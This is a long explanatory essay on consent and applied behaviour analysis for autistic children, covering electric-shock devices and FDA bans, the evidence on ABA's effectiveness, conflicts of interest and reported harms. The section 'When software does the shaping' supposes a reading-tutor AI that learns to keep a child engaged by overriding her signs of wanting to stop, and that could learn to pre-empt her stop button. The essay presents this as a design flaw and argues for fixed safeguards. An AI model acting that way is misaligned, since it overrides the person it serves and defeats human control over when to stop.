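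Cheryl McCollins enrolled her son Andre, who is autistic, in a Massachusetts residential school. Iowa Public Radio's *Disability Advocates Fight Ruling Allowing Electric Shock Treatment Back In Mass. Residential* (2021) reports that in 2002 staff tied him to a gurney and shocked him 31 times, which left him catatonic. His mother had never imagined that this could happen. This appears to be the same case that the Center for Public Integrity describes, in which a family sued over repeated shocks to a teenager who had allegedly refused to take off his jacket.

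In 2007 a former student phoned in, pretending to be a school official, and demanded that staff punish two students. According to The New York Times' *Parents Defend School's Use of Shock Therapy* (2007), staff gave the shocks without checking, and one child received 77 in three hours. The parents and the judge had approved a programme, but they weren't there when staff decided whether a swearword counted or whether a caller was genuine.

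The person wearing the electrodes couldn't withdraw either. Aleyda Martinez, a former resident quoted by PureSource News, says staff routinely shocked her for speaking out against mistreatment and for speaking Spanish. If she is right, staff were punishing behaviour that could have shown she didn't agree. Most of these accounts date from 2007 or earlier, and the centre maintains that it uses the device only as a last resort.

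### The attempts to ban the device

In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, proposed a ban on electric shock devices used to treat self-injury and aggression, and it made the ban final in March 2020. The devices stayed legal for other purposes, such as giving up smoking. The FDA had previously banned only two devices, prosthetic hair fibres and powdered gloves, according to RAPS's *Appeals court overturns FDA’s ban of electric shock*.

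The FDA's *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020) accepts that a shock can interrupt self-injury immediately, but finds no good evidence of a lasting effect. It weighs this uncertain benefit against the availability of safer treatments and against risks that include burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. It notes that trauma is more likely when someone has no control over the shocks or lives in fear of the next one. According to the New York Times, the 55 people with approval for the device in 2021 were all adults, and some had started as children. This gives some support to the FDA's doubts, because a lasting cure would have let them stop, though the centre could answer that their injuries would return without the device.

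The FDA received more than 1,500 comments, and the overwhelming majority supported the ban. Most of the opposition came from the centre and people connected with it, including residents' relatives. Former residents did not all agree, and three opposed the ban.

The FDA had in effect set a limit on proxy consent. Parents could no longer accept this risk on someone else's behalf, however sincerely they agreed and however carefully a judge reviewed the plan. The centre and a group of families challenged the ban, and in July 2021 a federal appeals court overturned it without deciding whether the limit was a good one.

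Sentelle's reasoning, which one of the three judges rejected, relied on two laws. One allows the FDA to ban a device, and the other forbids it to interfere with how practitioners use any device that is legally on the market. Because shock devices were still legal for smokers, the court held that the FDA couldn't stop practitioners using them to treat self-injury. It could have banned them for every use, but not for this one alone. That is strange from the point of view of consent, since a smoker who dislikes the shocks can take the device off. In December 2021 the full court declined to rehear the case, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021).

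Congress changed the law in 2022 to let the FDA ban a device for a particular use. Massachusetts was also trying to end the 1987 decree, but its highest court refused in September 2023, ruling that the state hadn't made its case on the evidence before the lower court. ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, lists what could change the outcome: new legislation, stronger evidence that skin shock falls outside accepted care, or proof that the state was acting in good faith.

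The judges had grounds to doubt the state's good faith. *Massachusetts top court allows electric shock therapy for disabled* (Lincoln Daily News, 2023) reports that the lower court had found that senior officials altered a 2010 report to remove a finding in the centre's favour. A year later they tried to stop shocks for new patients without reviewing the science. The lower court had also decided in 2018 that professionals had no consensus either way on whether skin shock was accepted care. ABA International's statement opposing skin shock came only in 2022, so it couldn't have influenced that finding.

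The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024. The agency's statement, reproduced in the Administration for Community Living's *FDA Proposes New Ban of Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive* (2024), estimates that about 50 people had a treatment plan that included the device. In late 2024 the FDA expected a final rule in September 2025 at the earliest, according to ANCOR's *Capitol Correspondence* (2024). The date then moved to May 2026, and JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out* reports that the month ended without a decision.

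The centre could therefore keep using the device. A spokesperson said 54 of its 347 residents were receiving shocks, according to PureSource News. That is close to the FDA's estimate for 2024 and to the 55 people reported in 2021. It is about 16% of residents, whereas about half of the centre's 234 residents had the device in 2007, according to Mother Jones.

### When software does the shaping

A parent who lets a child use behaviour-shaping AI usually agrees to much less than the Massachusetts courts examine. She accepts terms that are unlikely to mention the reward function, is told that the app will help with reading, and perhaps allows it to collect data. Laws on children's data can require her permission to collect information about the child, but giving that permission is different from agreeing to have the child trained to keep looking at a screen.

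The software may also change after the parents consent. A bandit algorithm, like those in the walking apps, learns which prompts work as it runs. By March it may rely on a tactic that nobody had thought of when the parents signed in September. A therapist who changed her methods that much could explain the change to the parents and ask for their consent again.

Leila, an invented seven-year-old, uses a reading tutor on a tablet at school. The school agreed to it for the whole class, and her teacher gets a quiet half-hour. The tutor uses the tablet's camera to estimate whether Leila is looking at the screen, and its reward is the number of questions she gets right in a session. After about eight minutes she starts to look away. She averages 10 right answers if the tutor ends the lesson there, and 16 if it plays a burst of music and animation, which keeps her there longer.

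An algorithm that maximises right answers will learn to play the animation when Leila looks away, whether she heard a noise in the corridor or has a headache. Over some weeks she may look away less often, because looking away never ends the lesson. Behaviour analysts would call this extinction, the same process that can wear down a child's protests in therapy. Her teacher would see her attention rising on a chart. The objection about trained assent applies here too, although no adult decided to ignore Leila's signals.

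Repeatedly turning away, closing the app or pushing the tablet across the desk is better evidence that a child wants to stop than a glance out of the window. Some children listen better when they aren't looking, and a tutor that stopped at every glance would teach very little. Designers can have the tutor respond to the stronger signs with an easier question or a break, then end the lesson if they continue.

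Adults' refusals can disappear from the data as well. The analysis of PEARL, Google's trial of walking messages, left out many people who had withdrawn or seldom wore their trackers. Some may have been busy or had a flat battery, and others may have tired of the messages. If a message adds 300 steps for the people who stay but drives others away, a system that learns only from those who stay will rate it highly.

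The designers of HeartSteps let the app send nothing at times, because annoyed users can leave. Leila can't delete the reading tutor, so her annoyance has no consequences for its makers unless an adult acts on it.

The simplest remedy is a stop button that ends the lesson and lets her keep any playtime she has earned. Leaving the button out of the reward function wouldn't be enough. A lesson that ends early still contains fewer right answers, so the software could learn to show the animation just before she usually presses the button. The designers would need a rule that learning can't change, for example that the tutor may not try to regain her attention once she has turned away twice.

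Adults could still overrule Leila, as they may with a child who won't learn to cross the road, but a named teacher would have to make that decision and record it. If she presses the button after eight minutes every day, her teacher should find out why before anyone asks the software to keep her there longer.

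## Does applied behaviour analysis work?

Parents who consent to ABA for a child usually hope it will change the child's life, and much of that hope goes back to one study. *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Young Autistic Children* (Lovaas, 1987) compared three groups of autistic children under four. Nineteen got about 40 hours a week of one-to-one ABA for two years or more, another 19 got ten hours a week or less, and 21 got no treatment from the project.

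By about the age of seven, nine of the 19 children in the intensive group (47%) had an IQ in the normal range and had passed first grade in an ordinary class. Only one of the 40 children in the other two groups had done so. The average IQ was 83 in the intensive group, compared with 52 and 57 in the others. At an average age of eleven and a half, eight of the nine still scored like average children on tests of intelligence and adaptive behaviour (everyday skills such as dressing and talking to people).

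Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but differences between the groups could explain some of it. Lovaas assigned children according to whether enough student therapists were free, not at random. *Differential Predictors of Response to Early Start Denver Model*, a later review, gives average starting ages of 35 months for the intensive group and 41 months for the ten-hour group. The project also turned away children with the most severe delays, so its results may not apply to them.

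Placement in an ordinary classroom partly reflected how well adults had handled the schools. If a child became known as autistic in preschool, project staff encouraged the family to move him to another school and start afresh. The programme also used aversives, which therapists have since mostly given up.

Lovaas, Smith and McEachin (1989), in *Clarifying Comments on the Young Autism Study*, answered their critics by citing what they called unbiased control groups and the several measurements they took before treatment. They have a point, because the two comparison groups came from different places and had similar outcomes, which makes it less likely that Lovaas had steered the least promising children into one of them. His study is decent evidence that the two years of treatment helped, but 19 children are far too few to establish that half of autistic children could do as well.

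### Effect sizes, random assignment and blinded testing

Later researchers pooled many small studies, which often used different tests. To put the results on one scale, they calculate an effect size:

effect size = (average score with treatment − average score without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points in the general population, so an effect size of 1 on that scale is a difference of 15 points.

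Cochrane, an organisation that reviews the evidence for medical treatments, examined early intensive ABA. Lyra, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for autism spectrum disorders?*, report its result for IQ as 0.76 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from 0.40 to 1.11, based on five studies with 203 children. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so the result is equivalent to 11.4 points, with a range from 6 to 17.

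That conversion is probably too low, because autistic children's scores vary more than other children's. In a larger set of data from the University of York, the standard deviation was 18.4, which would make the same effect 14 points. Cochrane's 2018 update reported the difference directly in points, which *Strategies for addressing the needs of children* gives as 15.4 for IQ and 9.6 for adaptive behaviour, from five studies with 219 children.

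An average effect can mislead if the groups being compared differ in more than the therapy. Suppose ten families get intensive ABA because one parent can stay at home to let the therapists in, and ten others go without because both parents work. If the first ten children do better, the cause may be the therapy, the parent at home or the family's money. Random assignment spreads such differences, including ones nobody has thought of, across both groups by chance.

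Results can also depend on who does the testing. A psychologist who knows that a boy has just had two years of therapy may wait a little longer for his answer, or accept a mumbled one. Blinded assessors avoid this bias because they don't know which treatment a child had. Parents can rarely be blinded, and a mother who has given up her job for the programme has a strong reason to see progress.

Most of the evidence on ABA comes from studies in which parents' choices or circumstances, rather than random assignment, determined which treatment a child received. Few parents want chance to decide how their three-year-old will spend the next two years. Random assignment is easy for software, and Google's PEARL trial of walking messages randomly assigned more than 13,000 adults.

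### What the pooled studies found

The most careful analysis of intensive programmes is *Intensive behavioural interventions based on applied behaviour analysis for young children*, from York (Rodgers, Simmonds and colleagues, 2021). The team asked the original researchers for each child's scores rather than relying on published averages. They obtained data on 491 children from ten studies, about two thirds of the children they knew of. The programmes ran for 15 to 40 hours a week, and the comparison children got ordinary local services or a mixture of methods.

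After one year, children in the ABA programmes scored about 9 IQ points higher than the others, and after two years about 14. The average child started at 59, so a 14-point gain would still leave most of them well below the general average of 100. There was no clear difference in adaptive behaviour after one year, but after two the ABA children scored 7 points higher, about half a standard deviation.

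The evidence on other outcomes was weaker. Only three studies had usable data on autism severity, and they showed no clear difference. Studies that used one language test found an advantage of about 12 points, while studies that used another found none. The analysis found no good evidence that younger children gained more, though there was too little data to rule this out. This matters because clinics often urge parents to start as early as possible.

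None of the ten studies assigned children at random, and in nine of them the assessors knew which treatment each child had received. Rodgers and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that bias explains some or even all of the benefit. Also, the children who didn't get ABA were mostly taught in groups, with far less one-to-one time. A child with an adult's full attention for 30 hours a week might learn more under almost any sensible method.

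One of the five studies in the Cochrane review used random assignment. In 2000 Tristram Smith, a former student of Lovaas, and two colleagues reported on 28 children, of whom 15 got intensive ABA and 13 got a programme in which therapists trained the parents. The intensive group ended up about 17 IQ points ahead, but there was no reliable difference in adaptive behaviour. Because the children were randomly assigned, it is harder to attribute the whole IQ gain to parents' choices. The results also suggest that a higher IQ score doesn't automatically improve everyday skills such as getting dressed.

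*Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)* (2023), an American-led review in the *BMJ* of every kind of early autism therapy, reached a more sceptical conclusion. It pools 252 studies with 13,304 children. The researchers removed weaker evidence in stages. When they kept only randomised trials, traditional behavioural programmes had a clear effect on one group of outcomes, emotional and challenging behaviour (effect size 0.58). When they also removed ratings by parents and teachers, that effect was no longer statistically significant.

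The loss of significance doesn't show that traditional ABA has no effect, because few randomised trials of it exist and each cut left fewer results to average. The conclusion also depends on which programmes count as ABA. Project AIM put play-based programmes that mix ABA with child-led teaching in a separate category, and these still improved social communication after both cuts. York counted such programmes as ABA. Readers who do the same can read Project AIM as partial support for modern ABA, but not for long drills at a table.

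Averages also don't show how many children benefit. *Using participant data to extend the evidence base for intensive behavioral intervention* (2010) counted the children whose IQ rose by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. They made up 29.8% of children in the behavioural programmes and 8.7% of untreated controls. At that difference of about 21 percentage points, a clinic would have to treat about five children for one extra child to make such a gain. Some of the other 70% of treated children may have learned skills that an IQ test doesn't measure, such as using a toilet or asking for a drink.

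The evidence for individual ABA techniques is firmer. Behaviour analysts have run many on-off studies like the one of Dicky's glasses-throwing, in which each child is his own comparison. The National Academies count 20 focused practices based on behavioural principles that a national clearinghouse rates as evidence-based. So ABA can certainly teach a child to hand over a "help" card, but it is much less certain that thousands of hours of it will change the course of his development.

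### Does more therapy work better?

The Council of Autism Service Providers' *Evidence About ABA Treatment for Young Children with Autism* recommends an average of 30 to 40 hours a week for two years or more. The council is a trade association of companies and charities that provide the therapy. It relies heavily on an analysis by Sigmund Eldevik and colleagues of 341 children from 15 studies, whom they divided by weekly hours:

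| Hours a week | Average hours | Average length of treatment | Average IQ gain | Average gain in adaptive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12 | 9.5 | 18 months | 11 points | 2 points |
| 13–25 | 18.9 | 18.5 months | 15 points | 5 points |
| 26–40 | 35.1 | 25 months | 22 points | 9 points |

The pattern is regular and is what we would expect if therapy works and children need practice, but the studies did not assign children to these hours at random. Families who manage 35 hours a week may differ from those who manage ten, and therapists may give more hours to children who respond well. The top group also stayed in treatment about six months longer. The table shows change from the start of treatment, so it includes whatever the children would have gained without treatment.

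Even taken at face value, the figures imply diminishing returns. Over the whole treatment, the top group had roughly 3,800 hours of therapy and the bottom group roughly 750. With about five times as much therapy, the top group gained twice as much in IQ, although it gained more than four times as much in adaptive behaviour.

Micheal Sandbank, who also leads Project AIM, and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. They pooled 144 studies with 9,038 children and found no significant evidence, for any type of therapy, that more of it worked better.

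The Council of Autism Service Providers objects that some people who dispute the value of long hours don't understand intensive ABA. A fairer version of its case is that the pool of 144 studies includes many short treatments aimed at a single skill. If ten hours are enough to teach a child to point, an eleventh will add little, but that doesn't show whether extra hours help in a programme meant to teach speech, play and self-care together. Analysing each type of therapy separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Comparing studies also has the same weakness as Eldevik's comparison of children, because studies with long hours may have enrolled children with greater needs.

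The council is less even-handed about smaller studies. It criticises a 2023 analysis of 178 clients of one provider, which also found no benefit from more hours, for using existing records. The council rightly notes that these clients averaged only about 6.6 hours a week, so the analysis can't test the effect of 35. But it cites a study of 1,468 children, which also used treatment records, as finding that those with more hours mastered more objectives. A child who spends longer in therapy also has more objectives to master.

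One trial randomly assigned 87 toddlers, just under two years old on average, to either 15 or 25 hours of treatment a week for a year, and to either drills or play-based teaching. Neither the hours nor the style made an overall difference to language, nonverbal ability or the severity of autism. The trial was small, and it didn't test ten hours against 40. Still, because it assigned the hours at random, it is the best evidence on whether 25 hours is worth choosing over 15, and it gives parents little reason to insist on the extra ten.

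The National Academies advise behaviour analysts to base a child's weekly hours of therapy on his goals, how fast he learns, his other services and what he and his family want, and they reject any single number for all children. For a toddler who starts at 15 hours a week, that could mean checking after three months whether he is using his new words at home before adding hours.

### The dispute over military families

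The Defense Health Agency, which runs health care for American military families, has had to decide whether evidence of this quality justifies paying for ABA. Its health plan, TRICARE, covers about 9.6 million people. Since 2014, TRICARE has paid for ABA only through a temporary programme, the Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration, which has about 16,000 people enrolled.

Under federal rules, a treatment can become a permanent benefit only if it is supported by "reliable evidence", which can come from well-controlled studies with clinically meaningful results, formal technology assessments, or the published positions of national medical bodies. The agency has maintained that ABA does not meet this standard. In reports to Congress, it has also said that about three quarters of participants showed little or no change in symptoms after a year, and that about a tenth got worse. Without a comparison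 group, those figures can't show whether the children would have done worse without therapy.

In 2021 the agency began requiring parents to attend training and complete questionnaires about their own stress, and it stopped technicians from delivering ABA in schools. To keep the therapy medical, it also limited goals to the core symptoms of autism. That limit could exclude some of the most useful goals, such as help with toileting or dressing, while allowing work on repetitive movements such as hand-flapping.

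Congress asked the National Academies for an independent review. For their 2025 report, the National Academies commissioned a new analysis of programmes that gave children aged two to nine more than ten hours of therapy a week for at least six months. The analysis found 37 controlled trials, four of them randomised. These showed repeated gains in IQ and adaptive behaviour, and weaker but positive results for language and daily living. The National Academies called the evidence as a whole "robust" and concluded that it met the Defense Department's criteria.

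They also accused the agency of a double standard, since TRICARE already covers speech, occupational and physical therapy for autistic people on less evidence. This is their best argument. If TRICARE covers speech therapy without 37 controlled trials behind it, the agency needs a reason for demanding more evidence for ABA. It could cite ABA's cost and the hours it takes, but that would be an argument about value for money, not about whether ABA is proven.

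"Robust" is still a generous word for this evidence, because 33 of the 37 trials did not assign treatment at random. The trials also tested much more therapy than most children get through TRICARE, the military health programme. The National Academies found that 60% of the children who got ABA through TRICARE had less than five hours a week, and only 4% had 20 or more. For these children, the evidence on focused techniques is more relevant, along with a record of whether each child is reaching their own goals.

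The dispute continued after the report, and senators took it up in a letter in June 2026. The government has twice extended the demonstration's legal authority, which now runs out at the end of 2028.

### Why experts disagree about the same studies

Eldevik and Svein Eikeseth, who co-wrote the York review, also wrote a 2026 analysis that recommends intensive ABA as the preferred treatment for autistic preschoolers. Renshaw and Weiss, two behaviour analysts who summarised it, report a large effect on IQ and a moderate one on adaptive behaviour. They also report that the studies lacked random assignment and that the assessors knew who had received ABA. The York review had found similar kinds of gains in studies with the same faults, and concluded that it was still unclear how effective different early therapies were.

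The main disagreement is therefore over study design rather than the numbers. One camp accepts controlled studies without randomisation as good evidence when enough of them agree. The other points out that studies with the same bias will also agree. If more determined parents tend to choose ABA, for example, pooling more studies makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Project AIM's results partly support this objection, since effects shrank or disappeared as weaker designs were excluded. But 14 or 15 IQ points is a large effect, and Smith's small randomised trial found one of about that size. Intensive programmes probably do raise IQ scores, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

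Experts also differ over what a higher score means. An IQ test requires a child to sit at a table, attend to an adult and answer questions, all of which ABA drills teach. Some of the gain may come from children who could already match shapes but have now learned to stay in their chairs. That is useful at school, but it isn't the same as becoming more intelligent. Studies have also mixed quite different tests, because children who can't score on a standard test get one designed for infants. Members of York's advisory group, which included autistic adults and parents, questioned whether IQ was a meaningful outcome at all.

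The standard of comparison also varies. *ESCAP practice guidance for autism*, written for European child psychiatrists, accepts that behavioural techniques work but finds very limited evidence that intensive ABA is superior. The American committee was asking whether ABA deserved coverage, and many families would otherwise have had nothing. In a country with good specialist nurseries, ABA has to produce better results than those nurseries do.

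Rodgers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that further reviews of the existing studies were unnecessary unless someone obtained the missing data. Reviewers have published more anyway. Families would learn more from a new randomised trial with blinded assessors than from another average of the old studies, particularly if the trial compared ABA with an equal number of one-to-one hours of something else.

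### What researchers seldom measured

Most studies stopped after two years. York found only one that followed children for seven years. That study found no advantage for ABA at any earlier point and no clear advantage at seven years, so it doesn't show that gains fade. The follow-up of Lovaas's children is more encouraging, but it has all the weaknesses of the original comparison.

How cost-effective intensive ABA is depends partly on how long its gains last. In *Intensive behavioural interventions based on applied behaviour analysis (ABA) for young children*, Hodgson, Biswas and colleagues (2022) estimated its cost in the United Kingdom per quality-adjusted life year gained, a unit equal to one year in full health. The cost was £46,768 if the gains lasted until a child left school, and £189,122 if they faded to nothing by seven years. The National Health Service usually pays up to £20,000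 or £30,000, so intensive ABA looked like poor value either way. The calculation relied on guesses about adult life, because hardly anyone has collected data on it.

Rodgers and colleagues found little data on the quality of life or mental health of the children or their families, and almost none on adverse events. The Vineland scale, the usual measure of adaptive behaviour, does cover communication and daily skills that autistic adults value. But no study in the York analysis showed whether a girl who gained 14 IQ points also had a friend, could refuse something she disliked, or was later grateful for the therapy.

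Early researchers measured IQ and school placement because schools and parents cared about them and the tests already existed. A programme can do well on these measures for decades before anyone finds out how the people in it have fared.

### Who profits from the answer

Many people who study ABA also make a living from it. Kristen Bottema-Beutel and Shannon Crowley (2021) checked a year of ABA research on autism in eight journals. In 84% of the studies, at least one author worked as an ABA provider or as a consultant who trained others in it. The authors disclosed this as a conflict of interest in 2% of studies. Of the studies that declared no conflicts, 87% had an author with one.

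A conflict of interest doesn't make a result false, and testing a therapy requires people who know how to deliver it, which is also why surgeons study surgery. But the conflict matters more when the assessors know who got the treatment, because the motive of a researcher who runs a clinic to see improvement can then influence what is recorded. Independent reviewers led York's team for this reason, although the team relied on data from researchers who had run the programmes.

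Payment adds a second incentive, because American insurers generally pay for ABA by time, in 15-minute units. At a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour, a child on 35 hours a week brings a clinic about $109,000 a year, and a child on ten hours about $31,000. The National Academies want behaviour analysts to set the hours based on each child's needs, but the analyst usually works for the company that bills for them. A clinic that teaches a child a set of skills in six months earns less for it than a clinic that takes two years.

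Private-equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, have bought 574 autism therapy centres in the United States, attracted by the steady income. The new owners may open clinics in towns that had none, which could help families facing long waiting lists. But the owners also have a strong reason to fill every hour an insurer will approve and to hire technicians as cheaply as the rules allow. We can't tell from the number of centres alone whether children in them get worse care or more hours than they need.

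Funders have the opposite bias, because an insurer or the Defense Health Agency saves money whenever it decides that ABA is unproven or that ten hours is enough. The Council of Autism Service Providers warns that funders could use the sceptical studies to refuse children treatment. Its members would lose income if that happened, but the warning is still reasonable. A parent who gets different recommendations from the clinic and the insurer could ask both for a few goals that matter at home, a date for checking them, and a checker who is paid the same whatever the result.

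## What is known about harm?

Researchers who tested early autism therapies rarely checked whether the therapy hurt anyone. Kristen Bottema-Beutel and three colleagues searched 150 reports, published over five decades, for any mention of adverse events, meaning any physical or psychological distress or injury during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. Only 11 mentioned any. The four reviewers write in The Transmitter's *Errors of omission* that none described a systematic way of looking for adverse events.

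If a girl gets a fever during the months of therapy, the reviewers count it as an adverse event. If she breaks her arm on play equipment during a session, they call it an adverse effect, because the therapy probably contributed to it. They reserve "harm" for lasting damage, such as a fear of one of the therapist's toys that she still has years later. None of the 150 reports mentioned harm in that sense.

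The reasons families gave for dropping out were more informative, but only 54 of the studies recorded any. Ten of those reported reasons that qualify as adverse events, eight reported reasons that qualify as adverse effects, and another 12 reported reasons too vague to classify. If the final scores leave such children out, the therapy looks better than it would with them included, just as a walking app can look better when annoyed users quit.

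The reviewers gathered reports of adverse effects that included injuries, distress in children and anxiety in parents. They also counted results where treated children did worse than the comparison group in areas such as language or play. Some of those results may be due to chance, since a study that measures twenty outcomes will often find one or two that are worse in the treated group. The reviewers think most children in these studies probably had no adverse effects.

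The 150 reports covered many kinds of therapy, but the University of York's review of intensive ABA found the same gap. Michelle Dawson, the early critic of ABA's goals, and fellow autism researcher Fletcher-Watson discuss both findings in *When autism researchers disregard harms* (2021). They argue that researchers and clinicians then treated this lack of information about harms as evidence of safety.

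They also argue, like Ne'eman, that the usual measures can count it as progress when a child loses something they enjoy. They list practices that could plausibly hurt children, including repeatedly provoking a child to find out what sets off his outbursts, using junk food as a reward, and treating signs of pain or fear as problem behaviour. They give no figures for how often any of these practices hurts a child, because nobody was keeping count.

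Newer figures on the reporting of adverse events are not much better. LaPoint, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science*, cite a count in which about 10% of 289 reports on early autism therapy mentioned adverse events, and only eight described how the researchers had monitored them. LaPoint and colleagues suspect some researchers saw less need for rigorous trials because they assumed psychological and educational therapies don't carry the risks that drugs do.

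*Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme* describes a trial in which researchers asked every family about adverse events, both before the programme and during it. About 9% of families reported at least one event beforehand, and 19% reported at least one during the intervention. After the first session, the rate was 10% among families in the programme and 11% among those in a lecture group. Most of these events were therefore probably the ordinary troubles of family life, which the researchers could not have judged without the earlier question and the lecture group.

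### The survey of trauma symptoms

Much of the published argument about ABA and trauma concerns one online survey. In *Evidence of increased PTSD symptoms in autistics exposed to applied behavior analysis*, Kupferstein (2018) asked 243 autistic adults and 217 caregivers about therapies and about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD relive a frightening experience, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. Kupferstein recruited respondents through social media, social skills groups and support groups. At least half came through a research registry, according to a later review, *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention*.

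Of the respondents who had been through ABA, 46% met the survey's threshold for PTSD. They were 86% more likely to meet it than respondents who had not been through ABA, which implies a rate of about 25% in the second group.

In *Evaluating Kupferstein's claims of the relationship of behavioral intervention to PTSS*, published the same year, four behaviour analysts (Leaf, Ross and colleagues, 2018) object that the survey was unvalidated and used leading questions, and that Kupferstein didn't confirm anyone's diagnosis and described the therapies incompletely. These are serious faults. The questionnaire's 26 items were written for Kupferstein's study, so meeting its threshold isn't the same as being diagnosed with PTSD by a clinician.

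The adults in Kupferstein's survey had received their autism diagnosis at 25 on average, so many of them can't have had ABA as autistic preschoolers. Caregivers answered for the children and had to judge whether a child was reliving something frightening. Kupferstein also predicted that nearly half of autistic children would meet the criteria for PTSD four weeks after starting ABA. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show when their symptoms began and doesn't support the four-week figure.

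In *Response to Leaf et al.'s critique of Kupferstein's finding*, Chown, Hughes and colleagues (2019) defend the survey but accept that its methods were weak. They point out that Kupferstein worked alone and without funding, while an ABA interest group and an anonymous donor who supports ABA paid for the critique. The critics' points hold up, and Chown and colleagues don't really dispute them, though the funding was a good reason to check. They argue more convincingly that a possible link to PTSD deserved an independent study with sounder methods.

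Such a study would have to account for how common trauma is among autistic people generally. *Trauma and PTSD Symptoms* compares 446 autistic adults aged 40 to 90 with non-autistic people of the same age and gender. The autistic group reported more trauma in both childhood and adulthood, and more severe PTSD symptoms after the researchers adjusted for the amount of trauma. An autistic woman who had ABA and now has PTSD may have it because of the therapy, bullying at school, or both. Kupferstein compared autistic people with other autistic people, which removes part of this difficulty, but parents may be more likely to look for ABA when their child is already having a terrible time.

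### What former clients describe

Interviews can show what people mean by harm, though not how common it is. For *'Recalling hidden harms'* (2020), McGill and Robinson collected accounts from ten autistic adults who had ABA as children, through interviews or an anonymous questionnaire. They advertised for participants on social media and through autism and ABA organisations. The accounts were mostly of damage, including to people's sense of themselves as autistic.

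Anderson (2023) interviewed seven autistic adults, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Autistic experiences of applied behavior analysis*. In Allen and colleagues' summary of the interviews, some participants credited ABA with teaching them practical skills, with helping them identify emotions and understand personal space, and in one case with "the gift of speech". But participants put more emphasis on lasting damage. They described feeling dehumanised and losing a sense of control over their own bodies, and some thought their schooling had suffered because ABA took priority over it.

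The same person can report both benefit and harm from ABA, which makes it hard even for someone who went through it to give a single verdict. A man may be glad that he can talk and still be unable to refuse a request from anyone in authority.

Jonkman, den Hartog and colleagues put similar questions to more people in a Dutch study, *Experiences of Autistic Individuals, Caregivers and Healthcare Providers with ABA-Derived Therapies* (2025). They held focus groups and then surveyed 219 people, recruited mainly through a national autism register. One autistic adult in the focus groups remembered a therapist pulling a teddy bear out of their hands and withholding it until they did the task properly. A parent was convinced that their son, who had a severe intellectual disability, would never have started speaking without ABA.

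The survey asked what had changed as a result of the therapy:

| Reported result | Autistic adults (33) | Parents (45) | Legal representatives of autistic adults (28) | Professionals (113) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned new skills | 42% | 58% | 54% | 74% |
| Happier and more relaxed | 18% | 36% | 39% | 61% |
| Signs of trauma or PTSD | 21% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| Began masking | 39% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
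| Too dependent on adults' approval or instructions | 24% | 18% | 0% | 20% |
| No negative results | 24% | 51% | 68% | 51% |

The four groups in this table were describing different people at different times. The autistic adults had their therapy about 21 years earlier, at an average age of 16, and more than half had an IQ above 115. The parents were describing children treated about three and a half years earlier, at an average age of nearly six, and over a third of those children had an intellectual disability. The therapy may have improved since the adults were treated, or the children may be too young to say what it did to them. Part of the difference may also be that the professionals missed what their clients suffered, since fear and masking are hard to see from outside.

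The percentages also come from small samples. The 21% of autistic adults who reported signs of trauma were seven people. Jonkman and colleagues found it easier to recruit people with good experiences than people with bad ones, and suspect that some people with bad memories did not want to talk about them.

The row on dependence is harder for defenders to dismiss. A fifth of the professionals said that clients had come to rely too much on adults' approval or instructions, although hardly any reported trauma. That fits the self-advocates' objection that a child rewarded for obeying may learn obedience along with the skill.

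Satisfaction with ABA didn't depend on its type, such as drills or play. People who reported more practices such as forced time-outs, involuntary holding or shouting were less satisfied, while those who reported more practices such as building on the child's interests were more satisfied. This doesn't prove that the first group of practices caused the dissatisfaction, because people who are unhappy with a therapy may remember more of its bad moments.

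Another recent survey, *Building on Common Ground* (D'Agostino, Bhana-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), found that 33 autistic adults worried more about ABA's side effects than 37 parents did. Both groups wanted early therapy to follow the child's lead. The survey is less useful on harm because the adults didn't need to have had ABA to take part, so it measures opinions of the therapy rather than its results.

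### Hospital records

Surveys depend on who volunteers and what they remember. *Mental Health Outcomes Associated with Applied Behavior Analysis* (Aguirre Mtanous, Koenig and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using American private insurance claims. It matched 17,120 autistic people under 18 who had received ABA with others who had no record of it, and looked at PTSD, suicidality, and the number and length of mental-health hospital stays. Those who had received ABA went into hospital for mental-health crises more often, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Mental health outcomes associated with applied behavior analysis*.

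This is a warning sign, and chance is an unlikely explanation in a sample that large. But it doesn't show that ABA put anyone in hospital, because matching can correct only for what the insurer recorded. Two twelve-year-olds could look identical in the insurer's files even though one has begun hitting his head every day. His doctor refers him to ABA for it, and four months later a hospital admits him for the same behaviour. His admission would count against ABA in the comparison, though the head-hitting led to both the referral and the admission.

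Insurance claims can also miss harm. A girl who hides her distress sees no psychiatrist and so generates no claim. The study stopped at 18, but many critics describe trouble they recognised as adults. Some comparison children may have had ABA at school without their insurer knowing, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

### From ABA to masking to distress

Masking, which researchers also call camouflaging, may involve forcing eye contact or keeping one's hands still. Autistic people may do it to keep a job or stay safe. ASAN argues that ABA teaches children to mask and that masking damages their mental health as adults, two claims that need separate evidence.

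Autistic adults who say they mask more also report more depression and anxiety, in both men and women, according to the review *Processes Associated with the Development of Depression in Autistic Individuals*. In another study in the review, researchers compared the autistic traits people reported with those a clinician could observe, and took the gap as a sign of masking. They also found a link with depression, but only in part of their sample.

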